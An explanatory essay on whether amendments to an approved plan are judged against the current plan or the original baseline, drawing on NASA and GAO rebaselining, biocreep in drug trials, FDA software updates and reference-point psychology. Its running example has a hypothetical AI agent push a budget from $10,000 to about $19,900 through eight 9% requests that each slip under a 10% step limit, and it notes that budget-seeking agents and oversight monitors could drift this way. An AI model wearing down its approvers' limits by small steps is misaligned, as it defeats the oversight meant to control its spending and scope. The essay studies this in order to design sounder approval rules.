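# Judging changes to an approved plan: against the current state or against the original baseline

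## What is being compared when a change to an approved plan is judged

Change control means requiring a decision before anyone alters an approved plan, budget or system. A plan may need to change because a price rises, a supplier withdraws, or the people who asked for the work want something slightly different. Someone then has to compare the altered version with something to decide whether to accept it.

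A proposed change to an approved plan can be compared with the current plan, including every change made so far, or with the plan as first approved. If the plan changes only once, the choice makes no difference. If it changes many times, each change can look small compared with the previous version even when the total change from the original looks large. Which comparison should the rules require an approver to make?

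### Staged execution

The question arises wherever work is done in stages. Someone proposes a plan, reviewers evaluate it, and an approver accepts it, usually with limits on cost, time and scope. At set checkpoints, the approver reviews progress and decides whether the next stage may begin. When circumstances change, the people doing the work propose changes to the plan.

NASA's *NID 7120 148*, which governs the agency's flight projects, sets out a formal version of this arrangement. At each "key decision point", an official called the Decision Authority decides whether a project may enter its next phase, and a signed memorandum records the decision. The memorandum must also state how far the project manager may change the plans without further approval. The rules leave the signatories to judge whether a departure from the agreement is significant, and if any of them considers it so, the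 memorandum must be amended.

The idea of dividing such roles among AI systems comes from Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, which other AI safety writers were citing by early 2023. Discussion of AI risk had long centred on a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans internally and acts on its plans. Drexler instead proposed an "open agency", in which people supply a goal as a prompt, several generative models offer different plans, and independent critics help choose among them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within time and budget limits, while separate monitors guide its revision. One large model could in principle fill any or all of these roles. Drexler thought the pattern best suited to long jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, and expected it to make the failures of imperfectly aligned systems less catastrophic.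 The researcher davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* and later replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

A reader of Drexler's essay objected that mostly aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, because the parts are under strong pressure to obtain larger budgets. Another replied that deception would leave a record in the logs, and that people would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them. This reply is weaker against budget requests than against lies, because every request may be honest, and someone would have to read the requests together to see a pattern. Drexler gives monitors the job of guiding revisions but does not say which version of the plan they should compare a revision with.

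Some current agents have a similar division built in. In *Plover* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, a planner writes and revises the plan but cannot act on the computer. Each revision is a structured update that a person can review. Completed steps stay fixed, and only pending steps can change. The planner also keeps the plan's full history, so a revision could be compared with either the current state or the original baseline, though keeping the history does not ensure that anyone makes the comparison.

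### The terms, and an example

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, to move its customer database to a new host. The company approves the agent's plan, which will cost $10,000, affect two systems and take the database offline for one hour. After work begins, the agent asks for eight amendments, one after another. It gives a reason for each, and each raises the cost by 9% over the last approved figure.

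| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | The plan or state as first approved, kept unchanged as a standard of comparison | $10,000, two systems, one hour offline |
| Current state | The plan or system just before the proposed amendment, with all earlier amendments included | At the fifth request, the plan with four amendments already in it |
| Amendment | A proposed change to an approved plan that needs a decision | Each of the eight requests |
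| Approver | The person, body or system that decides whether an amendment may go ahead | A manager, a committee or another AI model |
| Step comparison | Judging an amendment by how far it departs from the current state | A rise of 9%, every time |
| Baseline comparison | Judging an amendment by how far the result would depart from the original baseline | The new cost against $10,000 |
| Step limit | The largest departure from the current state that one amendment may make without fuller review | A percentage above which a single rise goes to a senior manager |
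| Cumulative difference | The distance between the original baseline and the state that would exist after the amendment | The new cost less $10,000, with any added systems or downtime |
| Rebaselining | Formally replacing the baseline with a newer version, so that measured change starts again from zero | After the fourth amendment, the company adopts the plan as it then stands as its new baseline |

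At the first request, the current state is still the original baseline, so both comparisons give 9%. From the second request onward, the comparison with the current state still gives 9%, while the comparison with the original baseline gives a larger figure each time.

People who run computer systems often use "baseline" for what the table calls the current state. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST gives several meanings for *baseline*, including the hardware, software and documentation of a system at a given point in time, a set of security controls, and a formally approved version of an item, fixed at a specific time. It defines *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed, and can change only through change control. None of these definitions requires a baseline to be the first version. The controls in FedRAMP's *Configuration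 Management (CM)*, which apply to cloud services for the US government, call for keeping a "current baseline configuration" and updating it whenever someone installs or upgrades a component. An engineer who checks a change against such a baseline is making a step comparison.

Cost is easy to compare in this example because it is a single number. To compare the content of plans, researchers in automated planning compare sets of actions. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues studied what happens when the world or the goal changes during execution and a new plan has to replace the old one, and they treated closeness to the old plan as valuable in itself. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) adopts their measure, which counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the database agent swaps one backup tool for another, the distance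 is two, because one action is removed and one is added.

Tewari uses this distance to work out what an agent should do when its plan breaks partway through. It can repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal and hand the problem to a person. The values of repairing and of replanning are:

Repair = *V* − Δ − *c*ᵣ − σ*D*ᵣ

Replan = *V* − *c*ₚ − σ*D*ₚ

*V* is the worth of the best plan still available, Δ is how much less a patched plan is worth, and the two *c* terms are the effort of producing each revision. The *D* terms are distances from the plan now in force. The factor σ, the "stability price", is the penalty for each unit of distance, which applies because others rely on the plan and human overseers may have approved it. Repair is better when σ(*D*ₚ − *D*ᵣ) is greater than Δ + *c*ᵣ − *c*ₚ. The two distances can differ considerably. In a benchmark of travel-planning agents that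 Tewari cites, replanning changed six to nine slots of an itinerary, while repair changed only one or two. As language models reduce the effort of producing a new plan to almost nothing, the stability price becomes the only reason to keep an old one.

This is a carefully reasoned step comparison. The penalty depends on distance from the incumbent plan, so the agent could make eight short repairs, incur a small penalty for each, and never incur one based on how far it has moved from the version its overseers first approved. Tewari does add a "patch debt" that builds up over repeated repairs, but this debt represents how old patches hamper later adaptation. An agent with too much of it rebuilds the plan from scratch, which may take it even further from the original.

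### When the baseline itself changes

NASA distinguishes replanning, which updates a project's working plans, from rebaselining, which changes its Agency Baseline Commitment. This commitment is the single official statement of cost, schedule and technical content on which NASA bases its promises to Congress and the White House budget office. A project qualifies for rebaselining when its estimated development cost exceeds the commitment by 30% or more, when outside events make a new baseline appropriate, or when its scope has changed or its work has stopped for a time. If a project over $250 million qualifies because of cost, Congress must also have reauthorised it. Cost growth that meets none of these conditions does not change the baseline, so a project that is 20% over, with nothing else altered, continues to show as 20% over.

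In *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains the main reason to rebaseline. When a project has fallen hopelessly behind its plan, the gaps between planned and actual figures grow so large that managers cannot see new problems among the old ones. A new baseline normally erases the accumulated gaps, so new problems become visible again, but the project loses its record of them. GAO tells managers to consider whether resetting the baseline is worth that loss, and it treats repeated requests to do so as a sign of severe underlying management problems.

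GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) surveyed a random sample of 180 of the federal government's 778 major IT projects and estimated that agencies had rebaselined about 48% of such projects, about half of those at least twice. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%), which are legitimate reasons. GAO warned that rebaselining can also mask cost overruns and delays, though the survey did not measure how often it did. The Coast Guard's Rescue 21 system, after rebaselining, faced a projected cost increase of 184% and a delay of five years. In an earlier review of defence programmes, GAO had found that rebaselining "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero", and that the Defense Department was not reporting the total growth since the first full baseline.

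The word "original" in "original baseline" matters because, after a rebaselining, the official baseline may already include many amendments, and a comparison with it covers only what has changed since. An approver who rebaselined after every amendment would in effect be making step comparisons, because the official baseline would always match the current plan.

### What each comparison tells an approver

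Someone making the step comparison asks whether this change is acceptable, while someone making the baseline comparison asks whether the plan is still what was approved. Either answer can be yes while the other is no. Suppose that, late in the database project, the agent proposes to drop all its earlier amendments and return to the original plan. A step limit might well stop this because the change from the current state is large, even though the cumulative difference from the baseline would be zero.

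Neither comparison shows whether the resulting plan is good. The company might have approved a plan with no backup of its customer records. An agent that followed it exactly would pass both comparisons and could still lose the data. Conversely, a plan might drift far from its original terms and still be well worth the money. To judge whether the plan is good, the approver has to ask whether it would deserve approval as a new proposal today, which doesn't require any earlier version. US budget officials apply roughly this test to rebaselining requests. According to GAO, an agency must show, among other things, that the new goals are likely to be attainable and that the benefits still justify continued funding compared with other projects.

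Another possible standard is the counterfactual baseline, the state that would have existed if nobody had taken the action under judgement. In the example, this is the company's position had it never begun the move, which may differ from its position on the day of approval. If the old host was going to close in the spring, the database would have gone offline without the move, and even an expensive migration compares well with that. A counterfactual baseline can't be looked up, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate may come from the party who wants the amendment.

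A reviewer can look up the original baseline only if someone has kept it, and systems for managing change do not always ensure this. FedRAMP has a control for retaining earlier configurations, but its stated purpose is to let operators roll a system back after a faulty change, and each organisation chooses how many versions to keep. If the company in the example kept only the last three versions of its plan, the $10,000 original would be gone before the agent made its fifth request.

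## How changes that each pass a limit can add up to a large one

Suppose the company in the database example sets a step limit of 10% on cost. Smaller increases go through, and larger ones go to a senior manager. All eight of the agent's requests pass, because each is for a 9% increase over the last approved figure. The cost goes from $10,000 to $10,900, then to $11,881, $12,950, $14,116, $15,386, $16,771, $18,280 and finally about $19,900. It has almost doubled without the senior manager hearing of any of the increases.

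### How far the total can go

Let *d* be the distance between two versions of a plan, *s*₀ the original baseline, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the versions after each amendment. A step limit *t* keeps each version within *t* of the one before it. The triangle inequality, which holds for any ordinary measure of distance, states that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. After two amendments, therefore:

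*d*(*s*₀, *s*₂) ≤ *d*(*s*₀, *s*₁) + *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ≤ 2*t*

Each further amendment adds at most another *t*, so after *k* amendments:

*d*(*s*₀, *s*ₖ) ≤ *kt*

If each change can move a plan at most *t* from its current state, *k* changes can move it at most *kt* from the original baseline. They move it exactly that far when each has length *t* and all go in the same direction. The rule does not limit *k*, so the total difference can grow without bound.

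Percentage changes compound. If each amendment can raise the cost by at most a fraction *r*, the cost after *k* amendments is at most (1 + *r*)ᵏ times the original. With a 10% limit, eight amendments can raise the cost to 2.14 times the original, or about $21,400. The agent's eight increases of 9% sum to 72%, but together they raise the cost by 99%.

Lowering the limit only delays a large increase. The cost can double in eight amendments under a 10% limit and in 70 under a 1% limit. A human project manager would probably tire of writing 70 justifications, but software can produce them in minutes.

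The same thing can happen to the content of a plan. Under Fox and colleagues' measure, swapping one action for another counts as a distance of two. If a plan has 20 actions and the limit for each step is two, 20 amendments can replace every action.

### Path length and displacement

The bound is the worst case. How far a plan moves from its baseline depends on whether its amendments go in the same direction. A hundred amendments of one unit each will move the plan 100 units if they all go the same way, but will leave it where it began if each one undoes the one before.

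Steps in random directions fall in between. The typical distance can be found by squaring the total movement, which gives one term for each step multiplied by itself, equal to 1, and one term for each pair of different steps. If the directions are independent and equally likely, the terms for pairs average out to zero. The average squared distance after *k* steps is therefore *k*, and the typical distance is its square root, or 10 for 100 steps.

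| 100 steps of one unit | Step comparison, each time | Path length | Baseline comparison at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Independent random directions | 1 | 100 | About 10 |
| Each step undone by the next | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Path length is the total distance travelled, and displacement is the distance between start and finish. The step comparison gives the same result in every row, so an approver who relies on it can't tell a plan that is moving steadily away from the original from one that keeps returning to it. The baseline comparison measures displacement, so it separates the three patterns, but it doesn't count the effort spent on changes that cancel out. If the database agent adds and removes a backup tool 50 times, the plan matches the original, but the company has paid for 50 pointless installations.

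Real amendments are rarely all in one direction or perfectly random, and even a slight bias matters in the long run. Suppose each step moves the plan up one unit with probability 55% and down one unit with probability 45%, so the average movement is 0.1 units up per step. After 100 steps, the bias has moved the plan about 10 units, no more than chance alone might have. After 10,000 steps, it has moved the plan about 1,000 units, compared with roughly 100 from chance. Someone reading the requests one at a time would find nearly as many cuts as increases. An agent that benefits from a larger budget could easily have such a bias.

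### A threshold and a moving reference

The failure requires both a threshold below which a change counts as nothing and a reference that resets after each approval. The approver treats a 9% rise as negligible and then measures the next rise from the higher figure, so no later total includes the first 9%.

If the approver keeps the threshold *T* but compares each amended plan with the original baseline, the cumulative difference can't exceed *T*, however many amendments there are. With a 10% limit, the database agent's second request would fail because it would bring the cost to 18.8% above the original.

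Alternatively, the approver could compare each change with the current plan, add up the sizes of all changes, however small, and reject any change that would push the total past a set limit. By the triangle inequality, the cumulative difference from the original plan then stays within that limit. This rule is stricter than the baseline comparison because changes that cancel each other out still count toward the total.

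If versions can be ranked from worse to better, the approver could also require each new version to be no worse than the current one. If C is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, then C is no worse than A, so quality can't decline over a series of changes. Requiring only that each version be "not much worse" doesn't ensure this, because small declines can add up to a large one. Philosophical puzzles about imperceptible steps arise for the same reason.

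A rule with no threshold is hard to apply when measurements are noisy. No trial of finite size can show that a new drug is exactly as good as an old one, so medical researchers allow a margin. They also often change which drug they use as the reference.

### Biocreep in medicine

When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, doctors generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead, so researchers test a new drug against an existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug passes if the results show, with reasonable confidence, that it is no more than a set amount less effective than the existing drug. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

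The margin works as a step limit. If the new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the reference moves, and effectiveness could decline from one drug to the next. Statisticians call this decline biocreep.

Suppose half of patients with an infection recover untreated. The first drug cures 80%, and each later drug is allowed to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the one before it. The later drugs cure 74%, 68%, 62%, 56% and 50%. Each is six points worse than its predecessor and would probably pass in a large enough trial, but the last is no better than no treatment. If each had been compared with the first drug, using the same margin, the 68% drug would have failed because it is 12 points worse, and the decline would have ended at 74%.

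Many trials instead use a relative margin, which requires a new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect. In the example, the first drug adds 30 points to the cure rate, so its successors would have to add at least 15, then 7.5, then 3.75 points. Three steps can therefore remove seven-eighths of the benefit, though it never reaches zero.

Poor adherence to treatment makes an inferior drug more likely to pass. If patients switch from one treatment to the other during a trial, the two groups become more alike, and a real difference between the drugs looks smaller. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%.

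### How often simulated chains decline

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, one against placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They measured effectiveness by a hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes on placebo divided by the rate on the drug, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. The first drug had a true ratio of 1.5, and drugs with a true ratio of 1.10 or less counted as ineffective. Each later drug had to keep at least half the effect of the standard, which in most runs was the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. Three worst-case approvals in a row, each keeping only half the previous drug's effect, would lead to an ineffective drug, because halving the effect on the logarithmic scale they used takes the ratio from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05.

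Such runs of bad luck were rare when each drug worked equally well in every trial. An ineffective drug was approved in 0% to 6% of series, depending on the setting. The 6% came from small trials of new drugs that were on average much weaker than the first, and larger trials cut it to 1%. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson described in most detail, the standard's effect tended to go up and down along the chain, much like the random steps above.

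The results were worse when drug effects faded. In one set of runs, the share of patients in whom the drugs worked fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if people who already have a drug that suits them stop volunteering for research. An ineffective drug was approved in up to 16.3% of these series, and the largest trials reduced this only to 10.2%. The analysis still assumed that the standard drug had the effect seen in earlier patients. When the analysis also did not account for the uncertainty in that earlier estimate, the share of series with an ineffective drug approved reached 48% in the worst setting.

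In most of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's runs, the new drugs came from a fixed population, so a weak standard would eventually face a stronger competitor. They also tried tying the average new drug to the current standard. This resembles amending a plan more than their other variations do, because amendments nearly always start from the current plan. In one setting where drug effects faded and new drugs varied little, this change raised the share of series with an ineffective approval from 0% to 23%, even with a correct analysis. The reassuring results for unrelated drugs may therefore not apply to plan amendments.

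Errors at the start also mattered, so a fixed baseline is a good standard only if it was measured well. In one setting with fading effects, an ineffective drug was approved in 19 of the 1,000 series, typically late in the chain. The first trial in those series had overstated the first drug's effect by more than usual, with an estimated ratio averaging about 1.93, against 1.74 in the others.

How common biocreep appears to be also depends on what counts as a failure. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) modelled antibiotics for pneumonia, where approving a drug that is meaningfully less effective than the best one available is harmful, even if the drug beats a placebo. By that standard, the risk of biocreep could be high even when drug effects stayed constant.

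### What happened in real trials

Surveys of real trials have found little sign of a general decline. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The risk of a bad outcome on the new treatment was 0.994 times the risk on the standard (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010), so there was no detectable average difference. The median margin in these trials would have allowed a ratio of up to 1.31.

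Among the 130 treatments that met the criteria for non-inferiority, 42% did somewhat worse than the standard and 58% somewhat better. If successive trials were independent, three in a row would favour the older treatment only about 7% of the time. But Soonawala and colleagues did not follow actual chains of drugs, and they wrote that their data were no evidence for or against biocreep. Trials with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

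Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, reduced that last problem by starting from trial registers, which include unpublished trials. They obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials. The average effect favoured the new treatments, and they concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

The margins themselves do little to prevent cumulative losses. *Most noninferiority trials were not designed to preserve active comparator treatment effects* (Tsui, Rehal and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 162 trials in leading journals and found that only 25 would have guaranteed that a passing treatment kept half of the standard treatment's effect. Another 14 could have passed a treatment that was worse than a placebo or an earlier comparator.

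In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used simulation to estimate how well the margins in 174 real trials would filter out worse treatments. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, about 52% of those that passed would be worse. If half were worse, 36% of those that passed would be. They thought the second assumption was perhaps closer to present reality, since surveys had found average effects near zero. This evidence suggests that medicine has avoided a general decline mainly because new treatments are better about as often as they are worse.

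There could still be a decline in one field even if the average across medicine shows none. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves. Manufacturers may test each generation of these devices only against the previous one, and some trials allowed relative margins above 1.5.

Most of the proposed remedies stop the reference from drifting. The 2015 pneumonia simulations led to the advice to compare each new drug with the best one available, not just the latest. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes that studies trying to shorten a course of treatment test all the lengths in one trial, so that no shortened course becomes the standard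 for the next reduction.

### A direct test of both comparisons

The problem is more acute for medical software because a company can update a program far more often than it can replace a drug. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update machine-learning software under a procedure it had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such procedures for a diagnostic program. They scored the program on sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update passed if tests showed it was better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other.

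In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

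| What each update had to match | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing updates with the last version failed under steady decline, as expected from the threshold-and-reset argument. Comparing them with the first version prevented that decline but performed worse in the other simulation. A baseline comparison protects only the original level of quality, so once the program had improved well beyond its first version, a much weaker update could still pass and the gains were easy to lose.

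Requiring each update to match every version approved so far did well in both simulations, though it slowed progress when proposals were very good. With large improvements in every round, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when each update was checked only against the last version. Feng and colleagues found that no automatic rule of this kind could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested that experts might carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

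These methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses the case where the patients and the data change.

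## Reference points in human judgement, and whether reviewers miss gradual change

In the database example, a written step limit let eight small rises almost double the cost of the plan. Many approvers have no numerical limit and judge for themselves whether a change is large. Psychologists and economists have studied what people measure a change from, and a few have tested whether reviewers overlook a gradual decline. The best-known experiment on reviewers reported a large effect, but a later attempt to replicate it failed.

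### Gains and losses from a reference point

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. They proposed that people care about gains and losses from a reference point, the level they perceive as no change, rather than about the total wealth they end up with, as standard economic theory assumed. For example, a bill for $11,000 feels like a $1,000 loss to a manager who expected $10,000, but like a gain to one who expected $12,000.

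In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used two principles to explain how strongly people feel a gain or loss. One is diminishing sensitivity, which means that a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. Going from a loss of $100 to a loss of $200 feels worse than going from $1,100 to $1,200. The other is loss aversion, which means that a loss has more effect than a gain of the same size. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman proposed, the felt value *v* is:

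*v* = *x*⁰·⁸⁸ for a gain of *x*

*v* = −2.25 × *x*⁰·⁸⁸ for a loss of *x*

A gain of 10 has a value of about 7.6, and a loss of 10 about −17.1. The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion.

### Ten small losses and one large one

Prospect theory alone does not support the common explanation that people tolerate gradual decline because their reference point moves. In that explanation, each new level becomes normal, so the next small loss looks small. But suppose an approver suffers ten losses of 1 and takes each new level as the reference point for the next loss. Each loss has a value of −2.25, for a total of −22.5, while a single loss of 10 has a value of −17.1. The ten small losses feel about a third worse because each one starts at the reference point, where people are most sensitive.

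The same holds for any number of equal parts. Splitting a loss of *x* into *n* parts and resetting after each one gives:

*n* × 2.25 × (*x*/*n*)⁰·⁸⁸ = *n*⁰·¹² × 2.25 × *x*⁰·⁸⁸

Splitting a loss into *n* equal parts multiplies the felt loss by *n*⁰·¹², or about 1.32 for ten parts. By the same method, the eight unequal rises in the database example give a felt loss 28% greater than one rise from $10,000 to $19,900. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) repeats an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which two $50 parking tickets can hurt more than one $100 ticket. The formula gives the two tickets a combined value of −141 and the single ticket −129.

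| Reference point during ten losses of 1 | Felt loss, first step | Felt loss, tenth step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the current state after each step | 2.25 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| Stays at the original baseline | 2.25 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Moves after each step, and any loss below 2 counts as nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An approver whose reference point stays at the original baseline feels the tenth loss less than the first, because it is further from that point. Someone whose project is already far over budget may therefore mind another small overrun less than someone whose project is on budget. Remembering the original figure does not by itself make a person stricter about the next request. Comparing requests with the baseline limits the total change only if the approver also enforces a limit on the cumulative difference.

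Gradual loss is easier to accept when the approver gives the small losses no weight. The approver may not notice them, may notice them but think they are not worth arguing about, or may follow a rule that exempts them. Such a rule has this effect even when the approver is alert, as with the senior manager in the database example.

The reference point also affects how much risk people will take. Arkes and colleagues describe an investor who buys a share at $30, sees it fall to $20, and expects it to rise or fall by $5 with equal probability. If the reference point is still $30, selling has a value of −17.1 and holding −16.8, so the investor holds. If the reference point has moved to $20, selling has a value of zero and holding has a negative value, so the investor sells. Similarly, an approver who sees a project as $10,000 over its original cost might be more willing to fund a risky attempt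 to recover the money than one who regards the current cost as normal.

These calculations describe people choosing for themselves, but an approver usually spends an organisation's money and may feel no distress at a 9% rise. The theory is more useful here for ruling out a tempting explanation than for predicting what a particular manager will do.

### Where the reference point goes

Kahneman and Tversky usually took the reference point to be the status quo, but said it could also be an expectation or an aspiration. They did not specify how it changes over a series of outcomes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) object that leaving the reference point open gives researchers too much freedom and prevents rigorous tests of such theories. The leading proposal, by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is that people measure outcomes against what they rationally expect, but the evidence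 for it is mixed.

If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, whether a rise feels like a loss depends on how predictable it was as well as on its size. An approver who has come to expect a 9% rise with every request would feel little or no loss at the next one, although the same rise would have felt like a loss at the first request. But the approver would feel just as little loss at a single large rise they had expected.

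In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) studied how people combine a series of values by showing 63 graphs of share prices to 55 students at the University of Mannheim. The students imagined that they had bought the share at the first price and then gone on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. For each graph, they gave the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy, which the researchers treated as the reference point.

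Many of the graphs came in pairs that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the price in the first graph went from €250 to €200 to €150 and back to €200, while the price in the second went from €150 to €200 to €250 and back to €200. Both series had the same final price, average, high and low, but their purchase prices were €100 apart. The average reference points were about €235 and €182, so more than half of the difference in purchase price carried over to the reference point.

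Across all the graphs, the first price received about 50% of the weight, the last price about 30%, and the prices in between about 20% combined. The highest and lowest prices had little effect of their own. Baucells and colleagues grouped 16 of the students as relying mainly on the purchase price, eight as relying mainly on the current price, and 30 as using a mixture that included the average.

*Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, the version published in 2011, adds that the weights on intermediate prices do not fade with age, and concludes that reference prices are "not recursive". A recursive reference point would depend only on the previous reference point and the newest price, so the first price would gradually lose its influence. An approver who always measures from the last approved version is using an extreme form of recursive reference point, because earlier versions have no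 influence at all.

In the database example, the average weights would put the approver's reference point at about $13,200 when the eighth request arrives. The proposed cost of $19,900 is 51% above that figure, 9% above the current state and 99% above the original baseline. On this evidence, people who can see a plan's history do not fully reset their reference point after each change. But the students could see the whole series of prices, while an approver whose form shows only the last approved cost and the new one does not have the original cost to consider.

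The wording of the question also mattered. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked students for the price that would be "neither a gain nor a loss", and the students focused almost entirely on the purchase price. The researchers think the students understood those words in the accounting sense. When the main experiment asked instead about feeling happy or unhappy, the current price had a substantial effect. A form that asks "how much has this plan gained or lost since approval?" might therefore direct attention to the original baseline, while one that asks whether the approver is comfortable with the new figure might not. This is a guess, because nobody in the study reviewed plans.

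### Gains, losses and closed accounts

Arkes and colleagues measured how far the reference point moves after a single change. In a questionnaire, 138 finance students imagined buying a share for $30 and learning a month later that it had risen to $36. They then gave the price that, a month after that, would make them as happy as the rise to $36 had. The average answer was $40.24. If the students still measured from $30, a price of $36 should have been enough, so Arkes and colleagues inferred that the reference point had risen by $4.24 of the $6 gain.

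Another 141 students answered the same question about a fall from $30 to $24. On average, the price had to fall to $21.49 to make them as sad again, which implies their reference point had dropped by only $2.51. The researchers suggest that people prefer to settle a gain and start afresh because this lets them enjoy the next gain fully. People resist settling a loss because doing so is unpleasant and would make the next loss hurt more.

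The difference between gains and losses was smaller when money was at stake. Each of 100 students traded imaginary shares that began at $20 and had gone up or down by $6, and was paid partly according to the results. Arkes and colleagues inferred the students' reference points from the lowest prices at which they would sell. The reference points had moved by an average of $5.93 after gains and $5.34 after losses, so in both cases the students had adapted to most of the change. These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the value function, for which the researchers used an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.88 to include as many answers as possible. They also tried 0.5, which gave a larger difference between gains and losses.

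Some students sold the imaginary share and later bought it back at the same price. This moved the reference point further, even though their holding was unchanged. In the questionnaire, the shift rose from $4.24 to $5.84 after a gain and from $2.51 to $3.07 after a loss. In the trading experiment, it rose by an average of $0.39, but a separate hypothetical version with coin flips showed almost no effect. Rebaselining resembles this sale and repurchase because it closes one account and opens another without changing the plan. It may therefore change how people perceive later costs, in addition to changing the official measurement.

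The difference between gains and losses suggests that approvers may adjust to some kinds of amendment faster than others. If an approver experiences a higher cost as a loss, the old figure should still influence their judgement. They may adjust more quickly to an amendment that brings a benefit, such as faster work because the agent can now use a third system. Arkes and colleagues studied share prices, and nobody has established that the pattern extends to permissions or the scope of a plan. Still, it suggests that a study of cost overruns might understate how quickly approvers adjust to an expansion that saves them time.

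### The experiment with jars of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, came closest to testing how an approver responds to gradual change. They argued that people judge new behaviour against past behaviour, so a reviewer who has accepted one small departure will more easily accept the next. Their example was an accountant who audits the same client for four years. If the client reports honestly for three years and breaks the law in the fourth, the accountant will probably object. If the client stretches the rules slightly further each year and reaches the same violation in the fourth, they thought the accountant would be much less likely to refuse to sign.

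In Study 1, 76 people in a university computer laboratory looked at photographs of jars of pennies. After three practice jars with known contents, they spent 16 rounds guessing how much money each jar held. In the next 16 rounds they acted as approvers. Each time, they saw a photograph and someone else's estimate, which they accepted or rejected. To accept an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

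The jar always held about $10 during these rounds, and the experimenters supplied the estimates. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates in rounds 11 to 16.

In the gradual series, each estimate was at first only about 4% above the previous one, but by round 4 the estimate was $11.21 for a jar that held $10.01, already past the 10% limit in the statement that the approvers signed. Comparing the estimate with the jar would have revealed this, if the approver could judge the jar well enough, but comparing it with the previous estimate would not.

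Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for one they rejected. The computer checked one round in ten at random and imposed a $5 penalty if the approver had accepted an estimate more than 10% from the true value. Gino and Bazerman designed these payments to resemble the incentives of an auditor, who gains by keeping a client happy but risks punishment for approving false accounts. Knowingly accepting a false estimate of $14 was slightly profitable on average, though risky, because it earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents.

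Over rounds 11 to 16, Gino and Bazerman reported approval rates of 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the sudden one. The gap appeared in every round:

| Round | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden rise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |

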